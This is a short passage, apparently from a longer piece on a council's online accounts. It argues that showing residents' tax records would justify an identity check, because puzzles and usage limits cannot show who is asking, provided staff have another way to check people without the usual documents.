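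If the account also showed a resident's tax records, the council would need to know which resident was asking, which neither a puzzle nor a limit can establish. An identity check would then be justified, as long as staff had another way to check people who lack the usual documents.
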